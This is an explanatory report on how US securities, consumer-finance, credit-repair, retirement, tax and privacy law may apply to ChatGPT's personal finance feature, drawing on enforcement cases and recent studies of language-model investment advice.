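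The staff suggested that robo-advisers tell clients that an algorithm manages their account, and explain its assumptions, how it might fail and how much people oversee it. They recommended putting the key disclosures before sign-up and making them hard to miss, for instance with a pop-up box. They also worried about questionnaires, because some firms built a portfolio from little more than age, income and goals, and gave clients no chance to explain an answer. The staff suggested that software flag contradictory answers so that the client or the firm could review them. A chatbot has an obvious advantage here because it can easily ask follow-up questions.

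Testing a chatbot looks harder. The staff suggested that firms test their code before release and periodically afterwards, make sure changes do not harm clients, and disclose any change that may materially affect portfolios. A conventional robo-adviser can run every combination of questionnaire answers through its algorithm and inspect the results. Chatbot users can type anything, so a firm can test only a sample of possible conversations, though it can be a large one. OpenAI moved paying users' ordinary conversations to a new model in October. An adviser making that change would want evidence that the new model's investment advice was no worse, and might have to warn clients that the same question could now get a different answer.

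Since 2002, an exception has let firms register with the SEC if they advise clients through an interactive website. The SEC (2024) reports that the number of firms relying solely on this exception grew from about 107 in 2015 to 261 in June 2023. Its examiners found that nearly half of the firms they checked did not qualify, and some had no interactive website at all. The SEC therefore tightened the rule in 2024 and gave firms until 31 March 2025 to comply. A firm must now have a working website, app or similar platform at all times and use it to advise more than one client on an ongoing basis. It can no longer advise a handful of clients by other means.

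Under the amended rule, software must generate the advice from personal information each client supplies through the platform. This fits ChatGPT fairly well. An account a user links through Plaid presumably counts as information supplied through the platform, though the wording suits a questionnaire better. The firm's employees may help clients with technical problems and explain how the algorithm works, but they may not generate or modify advice for a particular client. Perversely, OpenAI might lose the exemption if it registered this way and hired licensed planners to correct risky replies before users saw them. It would then need another basis for registering with the SEC.

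### PortfolioPilot, which registered

PortfolioPilot, an AI product, has already taken this route. Its owner, Global Predictions, is a San Francisco company that Davis Polk describes as a registered internet investment adviser. At the time of a 2024 SEC case, its platform used a chatbot to recommend how users should divide their investments, according to Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First Ever Enforcement Actions for AI Washing*. The company says more than 50,000 people in the US and Canada use PortfolioPilot to analyze portfolios worth over $40 billion.

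PortfolioPilot tells visitors that US law requires registration to provide personalized investment advice. PortfolioPilot is a competitor, and this reading supports its own decision to register, but the SEC staff's interpretation implies something close to it. The company accepts that it is a fiduciary. It gives investment advice only inside its app and only to clients who have signed a written agreement, and it describes the public parts of its site as educational. OpenAI has not drawn that line in ChatGPT, where users can type a general question about index funds and a question about their linked portfolio into the same box.

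Global Predictions was a registered adviser but still made false claims about its services, according to the SEC (2024). In March 2024, it agreed to pay a $175,000 penalty to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that the company had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", misrepresented its forecasts as expert and AI-driven, and advertised a tax service it did not offer. Its contract also included an improper clause limiting its liability. Financial Planning's *Beware, boasters* reports that the company claimed on its website to manage $6 billion while telling regulators that it managed nothing. One of its testimonials came from someone who had other business dealings with its chief executive, according to Thomson Reuters.

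These charges concerned what the company told people about itself and what it put in its contract, not whether its chatbot had recommended good portfolios. So the case shows that registration gives the SEC something to enforce, but it provides very little evidence about whether AI can meet the duty of care.

### Does the advice depend on the client?

A fiduciary must base advice on the client's whole situation, so Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether language models use the details they receive about a client. The study used 1,000 invented clients whose age, income, savings, risk tolerance and other details varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4) built a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products, once with web search and once without.

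Ross and Lo trained a simpler statistical model to predict these portfolios from the clients' details. That let them estimate how much weight each detail carried. To summarize the result, they squared each detail's share of the total weight and added up the squares:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

The "feature concentration" score is 1 if a single detail decides everything and 1/k if all k details count equally. GPT-4o's allocation to stocks scored 0.78, so one detail must have carried at least 78% of the weight. The simpler model explained 88% of the variation in that allocation, so it imitated GPT-4o well. Across most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight and income for very little, so aggressive clients got stocks and cautious clients got bonds. Ross and Lo call this reliance on one detail "heuristic collapse".

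GPT-5.4, the largest of the newer models, spread its attention more evenly. But the GPT-5.4 models gave different clients more similar portfolios than GPT-4o did, and web search made the portfolios even more similar. When two other companies' models compared GPT-5.4's explanations, they picked the ones written with web search as deeper 83% of the time. A user would probably have found those explanations more thorough and had no way of noticing that the portfolio was less personal.

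A heavy reliance on risk tolerance is not wrong in itself. Somebody who would sell everything in a crash shouldn't hold 90% in stocks, whatever their income. Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for anyone, only that one detail should not come close to deciding it. Still, their result bears on what a company may tell its clients. In 2017 the SEC staff warned robo-advisers not to imply that they consider a client's other accounts when making recommendations if they do not. OpenAI promotes answers "grounded in your financial context". If ChatGPT read a user's accounts and then let one remark about risk settle the allocation, that phrase might mislead. (Ross and Lo gave the models typed profiles, so whether this happens in Finances remains an open question.)

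### The same person, asked twice

So much depends on one answer, yet that answer is unreliable, according to *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, on a four-level scale. Among 3,712 households, 41% gave a different answer the second time.

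Bakshi and colleagues then described 800 of these households to seven models, changing only the risk answer. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.7, and Mistral's Mistral Large 4. On average, the recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. For households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Sending the same prompt twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains very little of the difference.

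GPT-6.1 Sol's recommended stock allocation shifted by 32 percentage points when the answer changed. On a $200,000 account, that would move $64,000 into or out of stocks.

Part of that movement may be good advice, because people's attitudes do change, and a financial crisis fell between the two surveys. But a separate group of 171 people, retested six months apart with no crisis, produced swings of about the same size. Bakshi and colleagues also estimated how far a careful adviser should move. If ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers and R² is the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and the other facts can predict, the weight to put on a surprising answer is

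λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

An adviser should therefore treat a one-level change in the answer as a change of about a third of a level in the client's real attitude, and infer the rest from the other facts. Doing so would shrink the models' swings by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. Unlike the swings themselves, this estimate assumes that each model's response when told the answer is very reliable reflects the model's standard for how attitude should affect advice.

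A company evidently cannot meet a fiduciary duty by mentioning it in a prompt. When Bakshi and colleagues told the models that they were fiduciaries and must act in the client's best interest, the swings barely changed. On the 100 households in that test, GPT-6.1 Sol's average swing fell from 16.6 to 15.6 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's rose from 11.8 to 13.4.

Warning the models that risk answers are unreliable worked for some of them, but clients who had refused any risk now got an average recommendation of 22% in stocks, up from 4%, which looks a lot like overriding them. Having the models put one clarifying question to the client worked best. In a scripted test, if the client then corrected the answer, the swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. If the client confirmed the change, the models still acted on it. SEC staff had suggested roughly this approach to robo-advisers nine years earlier,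 and OpenAI could presumably train ChatGPT to use it routinely.

### Better than what people do now?

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favorable picture, partly because it addresses a different question. It examines what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice all their lives.

Researchers asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing, in their own words. They then simulated working lives and retirements, with pay rises, job losses and market crashes. At each age, they gave GPT-5.2 a request from a survey respondent in a similar position, filled in with the simulated person's figures, and had the simulated person follow the advice. Virtually all the simulated people had saved more than $10,000 by age 30, which many of the real respondents had not managed at any age. Nearly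 all owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and kept a smaller share of their savings in stocks after 45. Economists have recommended roughly this pattern of saving and investing for decades.

GPT-5.2 was weaker on the details. It tended to recommend round numbers and fixed withdrawal rules, and it told people to cut their spending sharply after losing a job even when they had enough savings to cut less. It also let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them. A more structured prompt, which set out the person's finances and asked the model to act in their best interest, improved the spending advice but not the rebalancing. Failing to rebalance would be a problem for an adviser who had agreed to monitor a portfolio. Finances might do better because it keeps a user's data and goals between conversations, whereas each request in the simulation carried nothing over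 from earlier ones.

Advice also varied with who wrote the request. Simulated people ended up with about 5% more wealth at 60 when the requests came from men rather than women. Two-thirds of the gap in recommendations for stock funds arose because men and women wrote different things. The other third appeared when Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or the equivalent for a woman to identical requests. Labels for race made essentially no difference. A fiduciary who recommended less in stocks to a woman than to a man who made the same request would have to explain how her sex changed her objectives.

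Their main results held up in Gemini 3 Flash and in GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model, so they are not peculiar to GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's own benchmark, on which its two launch models scored 79 and 82.5 out of 100, should provide the most relevant evidence because the company built it for this product. But OpenAI has not published the tasks, the weight it gives to accuracy, or how human advisers would score on the same questions, so the results are hard to interpret. A fiduciary would need to know how serious the shortcomings were. A score of 79 could mean that most answers were a little less complete than an expert would like, or that a fifth of them contained an error as large as the one in OpenAI's sample savings plan, where the promised amount was more than twice what the plan's own figures supported.

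| Evidence | Models | Clients | Linked accounts | Comparison with human advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Lo | GPT-4o; GPT-5.4 Nano, Mini and full size | 1,000 invented profiles | No | No |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 800 survey households; 171 people in a second retest | No | No, only with what households own |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | GPT-5.2, with checks on two others | Simulated people using requests from real adults | No | No, only with observed behavior and economic theory |
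| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Thinking and Pro | Not published | Not published | Professionals graded answers; no human score published |

The three outside teams tested models rather than Finances, whose linked account data might well improve the advice. A brokerage history could show whether somebody sold in the last crash, which may be a better guide to their risk tolerance than a number from 0 to 10. But more information might not help. When Bakshi and colleagues gave the models answers to three extra questions about money, the swings shrank for some models, but not detectably when compared with how much advice differed between clients.

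The missing comparison with human advisers matters just as much. Bakshi and colleagues cite a study by Rumpf and colleagues in which a language model's advice responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as advice from people, including professionals. Human advisers may be steadier, but earlier research, which Bakshi and colleagues also cite, found that they often give similar portfolios to clients with quite different profiles. An adviser who recommends much the same thing to everyone will give steady advice when a client's answers change, but only by paying little attention to the client.

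### Who pays for bad advice?

A chatbot could probably deliver much of what the duty of care requires if a company tested it properly and made it ask more questions. But Andrew Lo, the MIT finance professor who wrote *One Size Fits None* with Jillian Ross, argues that a duty without liability is ineffective. A human adviser who gives careless advice can lose money, clients and a career, while ChatGPT has none of these to lose. If OpenAI doesn't have to pay for the harm either, calling the product a fiduciary would change very little.

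Adviser status would let the SEC bring a case under one part of the Act's fraud section by proving simple negligence, without showing that anybody meant to mislead a client. That standard suits software, which has no intentions for a court to examine. The main question would be whether OpenAI had tested and supervised its model with reasonable care.

In *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court recognized the Act's fiduciary duty but held that clients cannot sue for damages under the Act. They can only ask a court to cancel the advisory contract and return what they paid. A subscriber who lost $30,000 on ChatGPT's advice might recover a few months of subscription fees, and would need state law to get anything more. A penalty like the $175,000 that Global Predictions paid would be negligible for OpenAI. Lo's point therefore applies to the existing law as well as to chatbots. Registering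 OpenAI would create a duty, but most of its force would depend on how hard the SEC and the states enforced it.

The usual reply is that many people have no adviser. Human advisers are often expensive, and Choukhmane and colleagues cite research showing that their advice can be poor or distorted by conflicts of interest. According to surveys they also cite, about half of adults in the US and UK already use chatbots for financial guidance, which may be more than consult a human adviser. Without ChatGPT, someone with no savings and no stocks would realistically carry on as before, or perhaps ask a relative. Getting that person into a cheap diversified fund matters far more than whether they put 60% or 75% of their money in it.

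This is a strong argument for letting chatbots give advice, but a weaker one for excusing their makers from liability, because people without an adviser have nobody to catch a mistake and are often the least able to absorb the loss. A human adviser's repeated mistake harms perhaps a few hundred clients, while one by ChatGPT could reach everyone who asks a similar question until OpenAI changes the model.

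Liability could also make things worse for the same people. A company that faced claims for every poor recommendation might have its chatbot refuse to discuss investments, and wealthier users would go back to their advisers. The size of this risk depends on what the company would be liable for. The fiduciary duty has never required advisers to guarantee returns, which nobody can do. A claim that ChatGPT got a fund's fee wrong or ignored a debt in a linked account is much narrower, and OpenAI could reduce such errors by testing for them.

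## Which rules cover advice on budgets, debt, credit, tax and retirement?

OpenAI's sample plan for saving about $705 a month on a $110,000 salary contains no investment advice, so neither the Investment Advisers Act nor its fiduciary duty applies to it.

The plan could still cost a user money. OpenAI's figures cover 14 weeks, in which the user spent about $2,150 on groceries and household goods, or $154 a week. The plan sets a target of $125 to $150 a week and counts this as saving $125 a month, but someone who spent $150 a week would save only about $15 a month. Realistic savings are about $300 a month, so someone who had been spending every paycheck and set up the recommended $500 transfer would fall about $200 short each month and might start paying overdraft fees.

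The Consumer Financial Protection Act probably covers this advice. Federal and state laws on credit repair, debt relief, retirement plans and tax do not, because the plan doesn't address any of those subjects. But each of those laws applies under its own conditions, and the user's next question could make one apply.

### Is OpenAI a covered person?

The Consumer Financial Protection Act applies mainly to "covered persons", meaning anyone who offers or provides a consumer financial product or service. Most of the qualifying products and services listed in the U.S. Code involve lending, deposits, payments or debt collection, but they also include "financial advisory services" to consumers "on individual financial matters" and the processing of financial data.

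A federal judge read the advice category broadly in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Access Funding, LLC* (2017). Access Funding paid lump sums to people who had won or settled injury claims, in exchange for the larger stream of payments they were owed (a structured settlement). Maryland law required these sellers to consult an independent adviser first. According to the CFPB, the company paid a lawyer, Charles Smith, $200 for each letter confirming a consultation, and the consultations were phone calls of a few minutes. Smith argued that "financial advisory services" meant services like credit counseling and debt management, which the Act names. The judge said that these were only examples and that the kind of financial advice didn't matter, so Smith was a covered person.

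If deciding whether to sell a settlement is an individual financial matter, deciding how much of a particular salary to spend on dinner probably is too. The ruling offers only limited support for this, because it concerned a human adviser and came from a trial court at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that the CFPB's allegations were true. The judge also dismissed the claims over Smith's advice because the Act largely excludes lawyers who are practicing law, an exclusion OpenAI could not use. The CFPB filed an amended complaint three months after the ruling.

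The Act has its own exception for publications, worded more clearly than the one in the Investment Advisers Act. It covers data and recommendations "not tailored to the individual needs of a particular consumer". ChatGPT's generic savings tips might qualify if a chatbot can be a publication. The $705 plan, however, is tailored to one person's spending, and OpenAI published it to show that ChatGPT can tailor advice this way.

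The definition of a covered person doesn't mention compensation, so a budget made for a free user is the same kind of service as one made for a Pro subscriber. Free users are a hard case under securities law, where it matters whether advertising counts as payment for advice.

There is also an odd overlap with securities law. The Act leaves out securities services by a person "regulated by" the SEC, but it defines that group to include investment advisers that have registered, and OpenAI has not. So if ChatGPT tells someone to sell a fund, the CFPB could argue that this is financial advice within its own reach, at least until OpenAI registers. (The Act also exempts people regulated by state securities commissions, which leaves OpenAI some room to argue.)

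The CFPB could also argue that Finances falls under the data-processing category, which covers "payments or other financial data processing" for a consumer by any technological means. Finances appears to fit because it stores, sorts and totals transactions. OpenAI could reply that the Act's examples all concern payments, and that Finances makes none. It would have more trouble claiming the exclusion for companies that merely carry data. A company loses that exclusion if it selects or modifies the content, or if it handles financial data differently from other data of the same form, and Finances does both.

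OpenAI is very likely a covered person when it provides Finances. This is an inference from the statute and one trial court's reading of it, and no court or agency has applied either category to a chatbot.

### When is a wrong answer illegal?

A covered person must not commit unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP). Conduct is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the conduct's benefits. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision, whether or not the company intended it.

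The nearest precedent is the CFPB's 2022 action against Hello Digit, a savings app. The agency fined the company $2.7 million and ordered it to reimburse customers. Hello Digit charged $5 a month and used an algorithm to analyze customers' checking accounts, calculate how much they could save and move the money. The company said it "never transfers more than you can afford" and guaranteed there would be no overdrafts, but its transfers routinely caused them, and it often refused to cover the fees. Customers had requested reimbursement nearly 70,000 times since 2017.

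An oversized transfer based on the $705 plan could do the same damage. But Hello Digit moved the money itself, and the CFPB found the company deceptive because it broke its promises. With Finances, the user sets up the transfer, and OpenAI has given no such guarantee. The case is therefore more relevant to OpenAI's marketing promises than to ChatGPT's arithmetic.

A wrong figure in one reply is harder to classify. "$705 a month" is a misleading statement to a consumer, and somebody could easily act on it. OpenAI would argue that it is an estimate and that the user can see the figures behind it. A court would also have to decide whether each reply is OpenAI's own statement, a question nobody has settled under this Act. Unfairness might suit a pattern of errors better. If OpenAI knew that ChatGPT regularly doubled its savings estimates and didn't fix the problem, many small losses could add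 up to a substantial injury.

The ban on abusive conduct is the most interesting one for advice. As part of that ban, the U.S. Code (2024) forbids a covered person to take "unreasonable advantage" of a consumer's "reasonable reliance" on that person to act in the consumer's interests. The CFPB would have to prove both the reliance and the advantage.

Suppose a user owes $5,000 on each of two credit cards, one charging 27% interest and the other 12%. She asks which one to pay down with a $3,000 bonus, and ChatGPT picks the 12% card. If she carries both debts for a year, the mistake costs her roughly $450 in extra interest. ChatGPT can easily make this mistake if her bank shares balances but not interest rates and it doesn't ask her for the rates.

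Did she reasonably rely on OpenAI to act in her interests? The CFPB's *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices* (2023) said that reliance may be reasonable when a company holds itself out as acting in people's best interest, or takes on the role of helping them choose a provider. In 2013 the agency sued American Debt Settlement Solutions, which had promised to help people pay off their debts, enrolled them in a program and directed what they did. Covington's *The CFPB's Enforcement of the Prohibition on Abusive Acts and Practices* (2015) said those facts appeared to be enough for reasonable reliance. The tester's quotation on OpenAI's launch page, about paying off a mortgage, is a little like that promise, but OpenAI doesn't enroll anybody in a repayment program or deal with their creditors.

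It is harder to show that OpenAI takes advantage of her, because it earns nothing extra when she pays the wrong card. The 2023 statement would have helped the CFPB make that case. It counted revenue, market share and reputation as possible advantages, and said that it is often unreasonable for a company to benefit from, or be indifferent to, harm that follows from a customer's reliance. A company that kept collecting subscription fees while ignoring known errors might therefore be liable. But the CFPB withdrew the statement in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents, as ICBA's *CFPB withdrawing more than a decade of guidance materials* (2025) reports. The statute has not changed, but a court interpreting it without that guidance would probably require more than an honest mistake.

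The case would be much stronger if OpenAI had a hidden financial interest in the answer. In 2021 the CFPB sued SettleIT, a debt-settlement company that allegedly told customers it would work only in their interests, then prioritized debts owed to affiliated lenders. If ChatGPT picked the 12% card because its issuer had paid OpenAI, the same $450 error would closely resemble SettleIT's alleged conduct.

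### The power to sue and the power to inspect

The CFPB can bring an enforcement case against almost any covered person, but it can examine only some of them. Outside banking, it can examine mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size. It can also examine "larger participants", which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as nonbank covered persons that meet a test for their market. The CFPB has written tests for markets such as debt collection and student loan servicing, but none for financial advice, so ChatGPT's large number of users doesn't make OpenAI subject to examination.

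If the CFPB doesn't write a new rule, its most plausible option would be to designate OpenAI individually for supervision, on the ground that the company's conduct poses risks to consumers. It would have to give OpenAI notice and a chance to respond. The CFPB amended its procedures for such designations in April 2022, according to its *Fall 2022 Semi-Annual Report* (2023).

Inspection would matter a lot for a chatbot because an examiner could ask how often ChatGPT gets debt questions wrong before anyone complains. Enforcement often starts with complaints, and a woman who has paid $450 too much in interest may never find out. The CFPB may not have the capacity for inspection or enforcement. In May 2026 the Trump administration was appealing an order that required the agency to seek more funding, according to Hudson Cook's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026).

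Congress gave states the power to enforce the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices without waiting for the CFPB, and some states have their own bans. California's applies to anyone who provides a consumer financial product or service to a state resident, according to *Consent Order Chime Financial Inc* (2024), a settlement between the state's financial regulator, the DFPI, and the financial technology company Chime.

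### "How do I get my credit score from 640 to 700?"

A subscriber who asks this before applying for a mortgage may bring in the Credit Repair Organizations Act of 1996. Congress aimed it at companies that took money upfront and promised to clean up bad credit, but wrote it much more broadly. Under the U.S. Code, a credit repair organization is anyone who provides a service for payment, or claims to, with the "express or implied purpose" of improving a consumer's credit record or giving advice on how to improve it. The Act excludes tax-exempt charities, banks and creditors restructuring their own customers' debts. (OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but the company that sells ChatGPT subscriptions isn't one.)

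A company's advertising alone can make it a credit repair organization. FreeScore sold people access to their credit scores but left them to improve their credit themselves. In *Stout v. FreeScore, LLC* (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that its website and television ads still made it a credit repair organization. Venable (2014) quotes the court's reasoning that a company "need only represent" that it can provide a credit repair service, and reports its finding that FreeScore's ads went beyond information about credit. But in *Patricia Kielty v. Midland Credit Mgmt., Inc* (2017), a non-precedential decision, the same court upheld the dismissal of a case against a debt collector because the complaint did not allege that the company had claimed to offer credit repair.

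OpenAI now shows users their Experian scores and offers to explain them. A plan to raise a score by 60 points goes beyond explaining it and is advice on improving a credit record. The statute covers providing that service as well as advertising it. OpenAI's best defense is that people pay for a general assistant, whose purpose is not credit repair. That argument is stronger here than in securities law because this statute's definition depends on the purpose of the service. It gets weaker if OpenAI starts promoting Finances as a way to raise a score. No court has ruled on whether the statute covers a general-purpose chatbot.

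If OpenAI were found to be a credit repair organization, billing for a month of ChatGPT in advance could be illegal, because these organizations may not take payment until they have fully performed the service. OpenAI would also have to tell customers, in a disclosure required by the U.S. Code, that they can cancel within three business days and can sue over violations.

One of the Act's bans may still apply to OpenAI, because it begins "No person may". It forbids advising consumers to tell a credit bureau or lender anything about their creditworthiness that the adviser should know, with reasonable care, is untrue or misleading. If a user asks ChatGPT for a letter disputing a credit card debt as somebody else's, but her linked bank account shows two years of payments on that card, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have caught the problem with reasonable care.

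### "How little can I offer my card company?"

Many states license or restrict debt adjusting, debt management, credit counseling and similar businesses that help people deal with their debts. The traditional laws cover intermediaries between debtors and creditors. In *Ferguson v. Skrupa* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Kansas law that let only lawyers practice debt adjusting, defined as taking regular payments from a debtor and distributing them to creditors under an agreed plan. A chatbot that only recommends which card to pay first does not do this, and ChatGPT cannot move money in linked accounts.

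Some newer laws also cover advice. The Illinois Debt Settlement Consumer Protection Act applies to advice whose primary purpose is to settle a consumer's unsecured debt for less than the amount owed. A user who has stopped paying an $8,000 card balance and asks how little to offer is asking for such advice. If ChatGPT suggests an opening offer of $3,000 and drafts the letter, an Illinois regulator could argue that OpenAI needs a license. OpenAI would say that settling debt is not ChatGPT's primary purpose. The answer may depend on whether "purpose" refers to the single reply or the whole product, and no authority appears to have decided that for a chatbot.

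Definitions and exemptions differ from state to state, so a reply that needs no license in one state could require one in another. OpenAI's legal risk would also grow if its agents began negotiating with creditors or sending them payments, since those are the activities the older laws regulate.

### "Should I roll over my 401(k)?"

A 401(k) is an employer-sponsored retirement account. People who leave a job often move the money into an individual retirement account (IRA), a decision that can involve most of their savings. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the main federal law on workplace retirement plans, anyone who gives investment advice to a plan or its members for a fee can become a fiduciary, with strict duties of prudence and loyalty. A parallel tax provision applies the same definition of advice to IRAs, as Sidley's *Out With the New, In With the Old*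 (2026) explains.

In 2024 the Labor Department adopted a broader definition of an investment advice fiduciary that would have covered many recommendations to roll over a 401(k), but two federal courts in Texas struck it down. On 18 March 2026 the department removed that definition and restored a test from 1975, according to its *US Department of Labor restores long-standing investment advice rule*. IFEBP's *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 20 April and that the department has no current plans to write a replacement.

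Under the 1975 test, a paid adviser who has no control over the plan's money is a fiduciary only if all five of these are true:

1. The adviser gives advice on the value of securities or other property, or recommends buying, selling or investing in them.
2. The adviser does so regularly.
3. There is a mutual agreement, arrangement or understanding about the advice.
4. Under that agreement, the advice will serve as a primary basis for investment decisions.
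5. The adviser tailors the advice to the particular needs of the plan or saver.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT once whether to roll over a 401(k), and it says yes. The advice is individual but not regular, so OpenAI probably isn't an ERISA fiduciary. In 2020 the Labor Department said a single rollover recommendation could count as regular if it began a longer relationship, but it has since withdrawn that interpretation, according to Groom's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test*.

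Someone who links a 401(k) and asks every month how to divide it among the available funds is a closer case, because that advice is both regular and individual. The dispute would be over whether OpenAI and the user share an understanding that ChatGPT's answers will be a primary basis for her decisions. She may well treat them that way, but the understanding must be mutual, and OpenAI presents ChatGPT as no replacement for professional advice. This is again an inference, since neither the Labor Department nor a court has applied the test to ChatGPT.

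Members of a workplace plan can sue a fiduciary to restore the plan's losses, so the legal risk is greater than under the Investment Advisers Act. Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026) describes more than a decade of rulemaking and litigation over whether one-time rollover advice should carry that risk. For now, such advice usually doesn't, whether it comes from a person or a chatbot. Advice on which funds to hold may still make OpenAI an investment adviser under securities law.

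### "How much tax would I owe if I sold?"

A user might ask ChatGPT how much federal tax she would owe if she sold shares that have gained $40,000. If she has held them for more than a year and pays the 15% rate on long-term gains, she would owe $6,000. If ChatGPT has the purchase date wrong and the gain is short-term, she would owe $9,600 in the 24% bracket.

Answering a tax question does not require a federal license. The Treasury's rules for tax practitioners (Circular 230) govern lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In *Loving v. IRS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the IRS could not use its power over those representatives to license people who only prepare tax returns. A chatbot that estimates the tax on a sale is even further from representing a taxpayer than a return preparer is.

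OpenAI could more easily become a tax return preparer, which the tax code defines as someone who prepares all or a substantial portion of a return for compensation. OpenAI says that ChatGPT cannot file a return, but a company can prepare one without filing it. Under Treasury regulations, advice that directly determines an entry on a return can count as preparing that entry. For someone who doesn't sign the return, this mainly covers advice about events that have already happened. Advising a user in May on whether to sell an asset is therefore tax planning, while telling the user the next March what gain to report is much closer to preparation, especially if the sale accounts for most of the tax due. Preparers can face penalties for taking unreasonable positions. The IRS has not said how these rules apply to a chatbot subscription.

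OpenAI plans to let users get a tax estimate through Intuit and book one of its tax experts, which may keep some of this work out of ChatGPT's own answers. If OpenAI did become a preparer, that would also affect who supervises it. The Consumer Financial Protection Act generally keeps the CFPB from overseeing income tax preparers, but only for their work as preparers. The IRS would then be responsible for the reply about the $40,000 gain, while the CFPB could still take action against OpenAI over the budget in the same conversation.

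## What protects bank data once ChatGPT holds it?

ChatGPT can write a budget for a particular user because it holds a copy of her bank records. The bank keeps the originals under federal privacy and security rules. Plaid very likely has to follow similar rules, and OpenAI probably does too when it runs Finances, though no agency or court has said so. But those rules mainly limit sharing data with other companies, and put few limits on how a company keeps and uses the data it holds. A user therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own promises about training, advertising and deletion.

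### One payment, three companies

Suppose a woman on the Free plan pays a psychologist $180 by debit card on 3 November. A week later she links her checking account to ChatGPT and asks where her money is going.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) clearly covers her bank. The bank must tell her what it does with her information, let her opt out before it shares that information with most unrelated companies, and keep it secure. The opt-out doesn't affect the transfer to ChatGPT, because she requested that transfer.

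Plaid receives the payment record, identifies the merchant and passes the result to OpenAI. Plaid's main business is processing financial data, so GLBA very likely covers it too. In 2022 Plaid settled a class action for $58 million, without admitting wrongdoing, over claims that it had collected more bank data than apps needed.

Data about the payment can end up in several places at OpenAI. The synced record feeds her dashboard. If ChatGPT mentions the payment in a reply, her chat history holds a second copy. If she says that therapy is the one thing she won't cut, ChatGPT may save that as a financial memory. If her settings allow it, OpenAI can also use the conversation to train its models.

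| Who holds the data | Main federal law | Main duties | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her bank | GLBA | Privacy notice, opt-out before most outside sharing, security program | Yes |
| Plaid | GLBA | The same, plus limits on reuse | Very likely |
| OpenAI (bank records) | GLBA | The same, plus limits on reuse | Probably |
| OpenAI (everything) | FTC Act | Keep its privacy promises | Yes |
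| OpenAI (Experian report, if she links one) | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Use the report only for a permitted purpose | Yes |

### Is OpenAI a financial institution?

GLBA applies to "financial institutions", which don't have to be banks. The Federal Trade Commission explains in its guidance for businesses that whether a company qualifies depends on what it does, not what it calls itself. The definition covers financial activities listed in banking law, including those in the Federal Reserve's *List of permissible nonbanking activities*. Finances gives financial advice and processes or stores financial data for others, and both activities are on that list.

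OpenAI's best argument is that the Safeguards Rule covers a company only if it is "significantly engaged" in financial activities. The rule, formally the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2002), gives examples of businesses that are not, such as a grocery store that cashes checks for its shoppers. OpenAI could argue here too that ChatGPT is a general assistant.

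Other examples in the same rule indicate that OpenAI is probably a financial institution, at least for Finances. A business that prints and sells checks is a financial institution even if checks are only "one of its product lines". A car dealership that regularly leases cars for more than 90 days is one with respect to its leasing business. Finances looks more like the dealership's leasing than the grocer's check cashing, because OpenAI gave it its own name, dashboard and benchmark, and promotes it to users.

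OpenAI's newer products may strengthen that conclusion. A company that regularly transfers consumers' money is a financial institution, though accepting card payments isn't enough to make it one. The effect of ChatGPT Wallet therefore depends on whether OpenAI moves the money itself. The rule also covers "finders", which bring buyers and sellers together, and OpenAI may become one if it introduces users to credit card issuers through Intuit.

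OpenAI would still be subject to GLBA if it became an investment adviser, but its regulator would depend on whether it had to register with the SEC. The FTC's rule covers advisers that don't have to register, and the SEC has its own privacy and security rule for those that do.

### What the Privacy Rule leaves alone

The GLBA Privacy Rule requires a bank to give its customers notice and an opt-out, and would require the same of OpenAI if it is a financial institution. The CFPB writes the version that applies to most nonbank companies. The rule has exceptions for service providers, legal demands and transfers that the customer requests. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) describes notice and opt-out as the law's main focus.

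That leaves a large gap, because the opt-out doesn't apply if OpenAI trains a model on the woman's conversation, or uses it to choose an ad that OpenAI itself displays. In both cases, her information hasn't gone to another company. In April 2026, 45 organizations made a related complaint about the whole law in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to the Discussion Draft Amending the Gramm-Leach-Bliley-Act* (2026). They argued that financial institutions have consolidated so much since 1999 that a great deal of data now moves within them. They were writing about financial conglomerates, but OpenAI also combines an assistant, an advertising business and a payment product.

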